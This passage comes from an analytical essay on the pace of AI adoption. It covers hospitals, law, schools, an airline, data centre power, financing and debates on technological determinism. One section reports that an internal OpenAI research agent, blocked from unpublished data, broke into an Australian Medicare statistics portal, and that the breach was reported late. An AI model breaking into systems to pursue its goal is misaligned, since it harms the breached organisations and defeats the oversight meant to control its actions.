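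Narayanan and Kapoor cite this failure as evidence that safety concerns slow the spread of AI in high-stakes work, but it is better evidence that hospitals should be careful than that they are. The tool was already in hundreds of hospitals when the Michigan researchers published their test. It came with records software those hospitals already used, so adopting it took little effort, and many of them presumably trusted Epic more than they trusted any evidence about the tool.

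Medicine remained open to AI after the failure, even for sepsis alarms. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised another company's AI sepsis tool in 2024. In the doctoral thesis *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare Organizations*, Preti counts more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices that the agency has cleared, with more in radiology than in any other specialty.

### Doctors who did not wait for their hospitals

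The group behind *AI 2027* thinks that the sepsis tool is the wrong example. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they describe it as a relic of the 2010s, when a hospital had to buy a specialised model, connect it to its systems and train its staff. A doctor can simply open a chatbot. One of the group, a doctor in the San Francisco area, describes colleagues typing in a treatment plan and asking whether it has any red flags. The essay says that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and that this happened mostly without their institutions. (It also argues that the boldest adopters, rather than cautious hospitals, will set the pace.)

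The 76% figure matches a 2024 poll of just over 100 doctors by the trade publication Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for doctors. Only doctors who already used general-purpose chatbots could take part, according to the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024), so the poll found that three quarters of chatbot users, not of all doctors, consulted them on clinical decisions. *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care*, a 2024 survey of about 1,000 British general practitioners, found that 20% used generative AI in their practice. If three quarters of that 20% used it for clinical decisions, they would make up about 15% of all general practitioners. This is only a rough estimate because it combines surveys of different groups of doctors.

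AI Futures Project also predicted that use would keep rising, and it has. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, reports an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 doctors, 81% of whom used AI at work, more than double the share in 2023. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%. About 30% used it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, but only 17% used it to help with diagnosis. The 81% covers professional use of any kind, so it doesn't show how many doctors used AI without their hospital's approval.

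Many doctors now prefer chatbots built for medicine because they find that general ones are not always accurate or up to date, according to Ruprecht's *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots*. OpenEvidence, which makes one of the medical tools, estimates that 40% of US doctors use it daily. The publisher of the medical journal JAMA has agreed to let the tool draw on the full text of its journals, so part of the medical establishment now helps supply a tool that doctors first found on their own.

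### What informal use can replace

A chatbot can take the place of a textbook, a web search or a quick question to a colleague. Hospitals seldom require permission for any of those, which helps explain why chatbots entered medicine so quickly. The doctor still makes the decision and may face a malpractice claim if it is wrong. In the Sermo poll, 97% of doctors said they did some checking of the answers, though those who did none might be reluctant to admit it.

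A chatbot that a doctor uses privately has only the patient information the doctor enters. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the health publisher Wolters Kluwer, asked Microsoft's Copilot how to treat a urinary infection and deliberately left out that the imaginary patient was pregnant. Copilot suggested antibiotics that could have harmed the fetus. A system connected to the patient's record could have checked for pregnancy, but only the hospital can make that connection. A chatbot also responds only when asked, whereas a sepsis alarm is supposed to flag patients even when nobody is worried about them.

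Informal use also leaves the hospital with little evidence. If 300 doctors each consulted a chatbot five times a week, and its advice harmed one patient in every 2,000 consultations, it would harm 39 patients a year. The hospital would see 39 apparently unrelated mistakes by different doctors, because nobody recorded which decisions involved the chatbot. With a log of the questions and answers, it might discover that half of the mistakes involved the same drug, and fix the problem. It could also measure the error rate before letting the software do more.

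So doctors can use chatbots widely without bringing their hospitals much closer to letting AI act on its own. Doctors seem to want their institutions involved. In the American Medical Association survey, 88% said strong evidence of safety and effectiveness was critical for wider adoption, and 85% wanted a say in which tools to adopt. Clear liability rules came first among the regulatory steps that would increase their trust.

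Even when a hospital officially installs a system, doctors decide how much of its advice to take. Preti analysed 1.5 million of an AI system's treatment recommendations for kidney patients in ten countries. Doctors were most likely to accept a recommendation if it fitted clinical guidelines and the way they had treated patients before. Rejecting unusual advice may be sensible, since it is sometimes wrong, but a doctor who accepts only familiar advice gets little from the system beyond reassurance. Researchers can't tell from acceptance rates whether the doctors were right. They would need to compare outcomes for similar patients when doctors took the advice and when they rejected it.

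### Who may sell legal advice?

US states generally allow only licensed lawyers to practise law, which includes advising people on their own cases. A lawyer may use a chatbot to draft a letter for a tenant facing eviction, but a company that sells the same letter directly to the tenant may be practising without a licence. When a licensed lawyer does the work, the court has somebody to hold responsible. In 2023, for example, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

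Supporters of these rules argue that clients cannot judge legal advice for themselves. A tenant may learn that the advice was bad only after missing a deadline, when it is too late to fix the mistake. Lawyers also owe their clients confidentiality and loyalty, and can lose their licence for serious misconduct. Software companies have sometimes promised more than they had tested. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never checking whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000.

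Critics reply that the rules protect lawyers' income. Lawyers and judges largely write and enforce them, and the legal scholar Deborah Rhode found in *Policing the Professional Monopoly* (1981) that very few complaints about unlicensed practice came from customers who had suffered harm. Her finding is limited evidence, because people who cannot recognise bad advice won't complain about it. A stronger argument is that many people would not have a lawyer anyway. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems.

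The effect of a ban therefore depends largely on what the chatbot would replace. Suppose that 100 tenants have a good defence against eviction. Ten can afford a lawyer, and eight of those win. Of the 90 without help, 18 win, for a total of 26. If a chatbot helped half of the 90 win, the total would rise to 53, even though the chatbot was much worse than a lawyer. If its mistakes reduced their wins to 12, the total would fall to 20, and the ban would protect people. These numbers are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones.

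Legislators can move such a boundary quickly when they want to. In 1999 a federal court in Texas ruled that selling Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for preparing wills and other documents, amounted to practising law without a licence. Within months the state changed its law to allow such software if it carried a clear notice that it was not a substitute for a lawyer. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court began letting approved companies offer legal services outside the usual rules as an experiment, provided they reported data on harm to customers.

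### The school bans

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) reports that New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. New York had previously blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023 and reversed the decision a few months later.

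Schools have an unusual reason to refuse a capable AI system. An insurer wants a correct settlement and may not mind who or what produces it, but a teacher sets an essay so that the pupil will learn by writing it. A better model can reduce that learning further because it leaves the pupil less to do.

Research partly supports the districts. A Stanford review, described in Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026), found that only 52 of 1,686 studies could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

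Three randomised trials from 2026 show how much the results vary:

| Trial | What students used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* | Google's Gemini tutor in teacher-led lessons for eight weeks | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away* | Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools | Small gains, similar to those without the tutor |
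| Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | An AI tutor in university courses taught by 30 instructors | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course |

If scores follow a bell curve, the gain in Sierra Leone would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and the loss at the American university would move an average student to about the 36th. The trials differed in the students' ages, the subjects and the teaching, so we cannot tell from them which difference mattered. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, and stronger students gained most. Students in Tennessee seldom used the tutor, so that trial provides little evidence about the effects of regular use.

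This evidence justifies caution about giving every pupil a chatbot, but it does not show that all student use is harmful. A complete ban would also stop the supervised practice that seems most promising. A district can control chatbot use in its classrooms and on its networks much more easily than at home, where pupils are probably more likely to let a chatbot write their essays.

### How an airline learned when to trust its software

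Organisations can also change their minds about a system as they use it. *In Artificial Intelligence (AI) We (Dis)Trust?* studies a European airline, which it calls BlueSky, through 21 interviews, company documents and a week at headquarters. It compares three departments that had to choose between automation, where the software decides, and augmentation, where it assists a person.

The pricing department at first used its software for advice. On a route where BlueSky competed with a low-cost airline, analysts had always kept fares close to their rival's. The software repeatedly recommended higher fares. When the analysts tried them, the flights still filled, apparently because the two airlines served different kinds of customer. The analysts then tested the software on similar routes, got similar results and let it set fares there by itself.

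Then a train accident left people in one region with no way to travel except by air. Demand jumped and the software raised fares, as its designers had intended. The analysts stopped it and revised its rules because they did not want to exploit stranded passengers or damage the airline's reputation. They still trusted it to predict demand, but no longer trusted it to identify when the airline should not charge what passengers would pay. The study argues that trust and distrust can grow independently in this way.

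The cargo department's software once predicted room for 450 kilograms on a flight. A cautious manager sent only 350, but even that did not fit, partly because some airport loaders pack a hold much better than others and the software had no data on this. In response, the data scientists compared predictions with actual loads and asked other departments what was missing.

In the customer relationship management department, analysts used AI to divide customers into groups for marketing campaigns, but staff in the marketing department could not make sense of the results. The analysts had avoided consulting them to keep the work scientific. Later, the analysts began each project by asking how many groups marketing could use. The results were then useful to the people who had to act on them, although the software was no more accurate than before.

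This example comes from one company, where one of the researchers used to work, but it still shows the value of starting with a reversible decision. The pricing team could try the software on one route, compare the results and take back control within hours. A hospital usually can't experiment so freely with treatments, which is one reason it asks for clinical trials first.

### What the Medicare breach changed

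An AI system can also harm an organisation that never chose to use it. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

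Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an inbox for tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

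Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of OpenAI's Medicare breach "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and mandatory standards, including independent checks of models and penalties for companies that fail to report incidents quickly. It also accepted a recommendation to consider a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by an AI model. OpenAI has apologised for the breach and its slow response, as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports.

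The size of this reaction makes more sense if the government was judging OpenAI's conduct as well as the damage. If a small breach can stay hidden for months, a larger one could too. The planned rules mostly address that problem by requiring companies to detect and report what their systems do.

The government remains open to AI despite the breach. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, wants the government to use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. Officials also expect Australians to use AI agents to reach public services, and Services Australia was preparing for this in September, according to Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026). The breach also gave the government a reason to replace its vulnerable systems faster, according to The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026). Replacing them might eventually make AI easier to adopt,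 since old databases are one of the main obstacles to connecting it.

The failure could still set back other AI projects. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports closer scrutiny of data centre approvals, although data centres had nothing to do with the agent's behaviour. It is too early to tell whether Australian agencies will adopt AI more slowly as a result. The new rules might even speed adoption if managers become more willing to buy from companies that a regulator has checked.

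### Is a rule a safeguard or a habit?

People who want AI to spread faster tend to see institutional rules as inertia, while those who run the institutions tend to see them as protection. One way to judge a rule is to ask what error it prevents, what drawbacks it has, and what evidence would persuade the institution to lift it.

| Rule | Error it should prevent | Main cost | Evidence that could lift it |
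|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital must test an alarm on its own past patients before using it | Missed cases and floods of false alerts | Some weeks or months of delay | Good results on those patients |
| Only lawyers may sell advice on a person's case | Bad advice that clients cannot recognise | People who get no help at all | Results of similar cases with a lawyer, a chatbot and neither |
| Pupils may not use generative AI | Pupils handing over the work they should learn from | Lost explanations and practice | Better scores on tests that pupils sit without AI |
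| Airline staff can stop automatic pricing | Exploitative fares in an emergency | Staff time and some revenue | Good decisions in many past or simulated emergencies |

The hospital's rule is easy to defend because the test is a small burden compared with the harm it could prevent, and it ends with a clear answer. The airline's rule may last much longer, since emergencies are rare and evidence about them builds up slowly, but the rule is so light a burden that its duration hardly matters. The ban on selling legal advice is harder to justify in its broadest form. It denies the service to people who would never have hired a lawyer, and a state that forbids the service everywhere cannot learn how well it works. The school bans would be easier to justify if the districts said which results would end them and ran trials in a few schools in the meantime.

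A rule that fails this test may still have a purpose. Some rules protect a right instead of preventing an error. A defendant may be entitled to a human judge even if software would reach the same verdict more reliably, so evidence of accuracy would not settle the matter. Other rules have worked so well that people have forgotten why they were introduced. If an institution cannot say what a rule prevents, it could suspend the rule in one department and observe the results, as long as it can undo any harm that follows.

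## Can electricity, data centres and finance set the pace?

Even after a hospital or insurer has decided to trust an AI model, running the model requires specialised chips. Every request takes up time on these chips, which companies keep in data centres, large buildings with heavy-duty power and cooling. Copying software costs almost nothing, but a lack of chips, electricity or money could limit how much people use AI.

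### What has to be built

The table shows how long a company may wait for each thing it needs.

| Step | Wait | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Putting delivered chips to use | Three to six months | 2026 |
| Building one of the largest data centres, from empty land to operation | Under two years | 2026 |
| Getting a large transformer | About two and a half years | Mid-2025 |
| Getting a large gas turbine | Three years or more | Late 2025 |
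| Connecting a new power plant to the US grid | Nearly five years | Plants finished in 2023 |
| Connecting a large data centre to the grid in northern Virginia | Up to seven years | 2024 |
| Getting a US air pollution permit for a major new power plant | Up to a year after a complete application | Set by law |

The first figure is an assumption that Epoch AI, a research group, uses in its estimates. The second comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks construction through satellite images and permits. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie surveyed transformer waits. The turbine maker GE Vernova had sold nearly all its production through 2028 by the end of 2025. The grid figures come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the utility Dominion Energy. The figures for electrical equipment and grid connections are one to three years old, so the waits may have changed.

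A data centre can open in two years even though a grid connection may take five, because companies do many steps at the same time and avoid the slowest ones. Suppose a site needs 20 months for the building, 12 for chips, 30 for transformers and 60 for a grid connection. Done one after another, these would take more than ten years. If the company starts them all at once, it can open the site after 60 months, when the grid connection is ready. Buying a site that already has a connection cuts the wait to 30 months, and also buying transformers that somebody else ordered early cuts it to 20.

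The AI company Anthropic is expanding in this way. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five data centre projects for Anthropic in which the data centre developers contributed sites, permits and access to power. Some of these developers, such as TeraWulf and Cipher, had secured electricity to mine bitcoin. Other companies bring their own generators. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, ran its first Colossus data centre in Memphis partly on mobile gas turbines.

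The number of sites with spare power is limited, however. Once developers have used the best ones, the next company may face the full wait for power, so the speed of recent construction doesn't show that later projects can be built as quickly.

### Which step is slowest?

In September 2023, the chairman of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, said the main shortage was of advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, were still the limits on chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. By October 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) had used expected shipments of this memory to predict how many AI chips the industry could make. It added that delays in building data centres could keep some of those chips out of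 use.

Electricity has become a more serious limit since 2023. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. The slowest step differs between companies. Memory probably limits world chip output in late 2026, but a company that has secured its chips may be waiting for power.

### Why capacity for agents grows faster than computing power

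Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly six times in 2023. Growth slowed partly because 2023 was an unusual year, in which developers rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT's release.

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity to run agents, counting all chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' computing power grew only 2.6-fold. By these figures, each unit of computing power could support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before.

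Newer chips account for most of the difference, because running an agent depends heavily on memory. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model whose trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading the whole model takes about 0.87 milliseconds. The rack produces the next token for hundreds of users at once, so it doesn't have to read the model again for each user.

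Each user's conversation also needs its own store of intermediate results, which in the same example takes up about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens of text and 16 times as much for 128,000. An agent that has read a long claim file therefore uses far more memory than a chatbot answering a short question, and the chip's arithmetic units may sit idle while they wait for data. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, adds that agents keep returning to the same earlier text, which the system has to store and move between chips. A chip with larger, faster memory and better links to other chips can therefore run more agents even if its arithmetic is no faster. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for these features, and the 4.6 figure is based on it.

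Better software adds to these gains. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology fell.

### Is there a shortage?

Demand may be growing faster still. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens people want at current prices was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. If demand started at a tenth of capacity, it would catch up in a little over two years. If better chips raised capacity growth to 4.6-fold a year, it would take about three years, delaying the shortage by less than a year.

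But the tenfold figure probably overstates the demand for chips. It comes from token counts at Google and across all providers, and a token from a small model needs much less computing than one from a large model. If Google adds a short summary from a small model to millions of searches, the token count rises much more than the demand for chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that it does not know which models produce the tokens it counts.

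Its estimates of supply also vary widely. Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could have produced 500 million tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 if each request had 128,000 tokens of input, or 20 billion if each had 8,000. For short and medium requests, the chips could have handled all the world's AI use at the time. A shortage was likely only if many people wanted large models to do long tasks, as programmers who use agents do.

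### Training a model and serving its users

Training a large model uses many chips for months. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers prefer to put them in one place or in a few closely linked ones. Users' requests are independent of each other, so a developer can send them to any data centre with room. A two-year delay at one huge site could therefore postpone the next model without much effect on people using the current one.

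The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with computing power equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be about 2.5 times as much in 14 months, slower than the recent trend, though another site could overtake Hyperion.

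Training models and serving users also draw on the same chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how OpenAI and its largest rivals divide their chips among research, training and serving users. When demand jumps, a developer can take chips from research or limit how much its customers use.

The best-known laboratories can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows for a while, because they use only part of that supply. Spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had about 20–30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. If their share were a quarter and their computing power grew 3.5 times a year while the world's supply grew 2.6 times, they would need all of it in less than five years. Their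 growth would have to slow before then, even if they could outbid everyone else.

### Local opposition

According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, so American towns and counties have unusual influence over the world's supply. Residents object to data centres' noise, their use of water and land, and their effect on electricity bills.

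Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counts disputed projects using news reports, official records and campaign groups' posts. It found $64 billion of US projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, including $18 billion blocked. It counted another $98 billion in the following three months. These totals use the full announced value of each project, so a short delay counts as much as a long one. A project that moves to the next county still counts as blocked. The totals are better evidence that opposition was spreading than of how much computing power it prevented.

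In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected Project Blue, a large data centre that needed the city to annex its site so it could get city water. The developer then changed the cooling system and kept pursuing the same site, which remained outside the city. That same month, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year. Legislators in several states, including New York and Georgia, proposed statewide moratoria in early 2026.

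Data centres can raise bills even for households far away. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available when demand is highest. Electricity suppliers pay for this and pass the cost on to customers. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt a day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26, because demand was growing and developers could not build new plants in time. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 63% of the cost for 2025–26, or $9.3 billion, to existing and expected data centres. Plant retirements and changes to the auction rules also raised the price.

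Candidates of both parties campaigned on electricity bills in the November 2026 elections, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in Transformer. Local results may still matter a great deal to developers, because local governments often control land use. A headline in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, the newsletter issue that carried Linford (2026), put the Nasdaq 100's losses after the data centre votes at about $1.8 trillion. But control of Congress changed in the same election, so the timing alone cannot show that those votes caused the fall.

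### Building with borrowed money

Until recently, the largest cloud companies could pay for construction with cash from their operations. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed that cash in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth would then depend more on lenders and investors.

Debt lets a company build long before it has earned the money. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American data centres, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's lease payments will repay that debt. Other companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build the five data centres.

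Anthropic had a short financial record, so larger companies guaranteed part of the debt. The chip designer Broadcom, which supplies the systems, backs $30 billion of the $34.5 billion total. If Anthropic stopped paying while the full amount was outstanding, and the chips sold for $15 billion, that money would go to the lenders with Broadcom's guarantee, and Broadcom would pay them the other $15 billion. The lenders of the remaining $4.5 billion would get nothing. They charge 8.5% interest for taking this risk, whereas most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75%.

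Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power, but The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of capacity, roughly what a large nuclear reactor supplies, can cost as much as $50 billion. The Anthropic deals are good evidence that lenders were willing to lend in early 2026, but they can't show that lenders will remain willing as the sums grow.

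The same contracts make the system harder to redirect. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the cloud company Fluidstack has signed a ten-year lease for space that Anthropic will use. Rent is due whether or not the chips are busy, so everyone in the chain has a reason to find paying uses for them, and to resist a rule that would leave them idle. (Hughes would have recognised this as momentum.)

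Debt can also make new projects stop suddenly when growth disappoints. 24/7 Wall St. (2026) quotes Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, as saying that small changes in growth compound until "the range of outcomes starts to be really, really wide". A developer that has committed to paying rent for 2028 still owes it if it grows more slowly than expected. If lenders then lose confidence, they can stop funding new projects within weeks, even those that have land, permits and power.

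Guarantees spread this risk, but they also tie the companies' finances together. Google supplies Anthropic's chips, has invested in the company and guarantees part of Fluidstack's rent. If Anthropic failed, Google could lose a customer and an investment and have to pay rent on the data centres at the same time.

The Bank of England warned about such links in its late November 2026 Financial Stability Report. As Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank also thought share prices looked stretched on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

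### Has infrastructure restricted use so far?

In spring 2026 Anthropic reduced what customers could use at peak hours and encouraged them to work at quieter times, which raises the load factor of its chips. Alderson, a blogger, noted that Anthropic's chatbot site had problems for nearly eight hours over 30 days (98.92% availability) and took this as a sign that computing capacity was short. Software faults can also cause outages. Evans says in *Ways to think about token pricing* that capacity has been short since 2022, but that the crunch in the first half of 2026 came from sudden demand for one use, software development.

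Chips have become more expensive to rent even as tokens have become cheaper. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that chip rents at specialist cloud companies rose 48% in a year. Business customers of the card provider Ramp paid 43% less per token, while the number of tokens they used rose elevenfold. After both price changes, a provider has to sell about 2.6 times as many tokens from each chip to cover the same share of its rent. Smaller models and techniques such as reusing past answers make this possible.

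Cheaper tokens do not guarantee a lower bill, because an agent may use thousands of times as many tokens as answering a person's question does. The customer-support company that doubled its code output kept paying for AI tools as its bill rose sharply, but a poorer firm might have stopped much earlier.

With more chips, prices would presumably have fallen further and programmers would have run more agents. Infrastructure has therefore restricted the heaviest users, and it could restrict many more if agents become as common in other office work as they are in software development. Infrastructure explains much less about who uses AI at all. Most US firms report no recent use of AI, although a basic chatbot is free. Medical secretaries who avoid AI because of privacy rules would still avoid it if more data centres opened.

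## Would more capable AI remove these bottlenecks?

Much more capable AI might get past a hospital's privacy rules, which more data centres would not do. It could run on the hospital's own computers, so that no patient's record left the building, or work so well that the hospital relaxed the rules. People who expect AI to spread quickly think it would overcome many obstacles in ways like these. Critics call them technological determinists, but that label combines three claims that someone can hold separately: that technology advances along a predictable path, that people adopt it quickly once it exists, and that its effect on society is fixed.

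### Three claims under one label

In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner argued that technology follows a predictable path. Steam mills followed hand mills, he argued, because each stage of technology depends on the knowledge and industrial skill of the one before. As evidence, he noted that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. He also thought that machinery influences what work people do and how firms organise it, but he limited technological determinism to periods when capitalism has freed technical change and the institutions that might guide it are still weak.

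In *Karl Marx and the Three Faces of Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber (1990) sorted determinist writing by what is supposed to drive events. Some writers mean that people have stopped asking whether a technology is good and judge it only by its efficiency. Others mean that technology has unintended effects. Bimber thought neither view should be called determinism, because in the first, people's values still drive events, and in the second, the effects need not be inevitable. He reserved the term for the view that the laws of nature and existing technology leave only one possible future, a view that very few people who write about AI hold.

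Allan Dafoe (2015), in *On Technological Determinism*, argued that useful technology spreads in the long run whether or not most people want it, because armies and firms that turn it down tend to lose to those that adopt it. Japan's rulers, for example, kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853. Within a few decades Japan had railways, a conscript army and a steam-powered navy. Dafoe thinks this pressure is easiest to see over long periods and large areas, while someone studying one place over a few years will mostly see people making choices. London's electricity supply fits both descriptions. Local politics kept it fragmented for decades, but Britain eventually built a national grid.

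AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, only loosely accepts the idea of a predictable path. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, it expected AI to start improving itself rapidly sometime in the following two to ten years, a wide range. It claims that use will then spread quickly, but mainly among a few kinds of adopter. It also rejects the idea that the outcome is fixed. *AI 2027* has two endings, and in one of them the leading American developer slows down. In November 2026, members of the group called for an industry-wide pause.

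### Why use might spread quickly

AI Futures Project thinks that the boldest adopters set the pace of diffusion, and that people who expect it to be slow are looking at the most cautious ones. One of its examples is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Grok's developer briefly took it offline, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions.

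How much the boldest adopters matter depends on what one wants to predict. In an economy of equal-sized firms, if 5% doubled their output with AI and the rest did not change, total output would rise by only 5%. Bold adopters therefore have little effect on national output until others copy them. But a single bold adopter could matter a great deal if it used AI to design weapons or better AI.

For this reason, most of the argument in *AI 2027* concerns AI laboratories, governments and armies. Laboratories face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so they can put new capabilities to use with little delay. For governments, AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. For armies, it cites $800 million of US Defense Department contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which came earlier than its scenario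 had assumed. These contracts do not show how much soldiers use AI or for what. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so they make no forecast for one of the three groups most important to *AI 2027*.

AI Futures Project also expects that laboratories with superintelligence could use it to cut red tape by influencing bureaucracies. AI could certainly help officials process permits faster, but the two sides disagree about how far it could influence them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, whereas AI Futures Project sees no reason why persuasion should be limited to the human level. Even a persuaded official may lack the power to change a law. Opponents of a data centre would also have AI, which could make an objection as easy to write as an application.

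In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that an AI system that learned as people do would be easier to bring into a firm than a new employee. It could read all the firm's messages and files in minutes. Hiring a person is risky, whereas the firm could copy an AI system that had already proved capable. Patel quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who says that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy immediately and that human-level AI could do the same.

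Patel therefore dismisses slow diffusion as "cope", a comforting excuse for models that are not yet good enough. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel put AI companies' revenue at about a ten-thousandth of what it would be if models could do the same work. Patel thinks the models lack the ability to learn on the job. One biologist Patel met has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. Engineers could train a model to do that, but building a new training programme for every small task in every laboratory would not be worthwhile. People learn such tasks from a few corrections. Patel expected AI to need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do.

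Patel therefore expects slow deployment of current models and fast deployment of their successors. The comparison with immigrants is a weak point in this argument. An excellent foreign doctor may still have to pass local exams before treating anyone, and immigrants who do fit in quickly enter a system built for people, with employment contracts, references and professional licences. An AI system would need some replacement for each of these.

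The evidence on why people don't use AI is also mixed. Medical secretaries use it far less than its technical suitability for their tasks would predict, which looks like slow diffusion. But Patel could answer that these measures of suitability leave out knowledge specific to each office, which the models cannot learn. A better test would be to give the same offices a model that learns on the job and see whether the secretaries' use rises to the predicted level.

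### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast of fast change in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In it, he imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at least ten times as fast as a human. He predicted that it could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Kapoor and colleagues link to the essay when they describe the technological determinism of AI companies' leaders.

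The label doesn't fit the essay very well, because Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed.
- Some questions need data that nobody has.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and institutions restrict what people may do.
- Physical laws cannot be broken.

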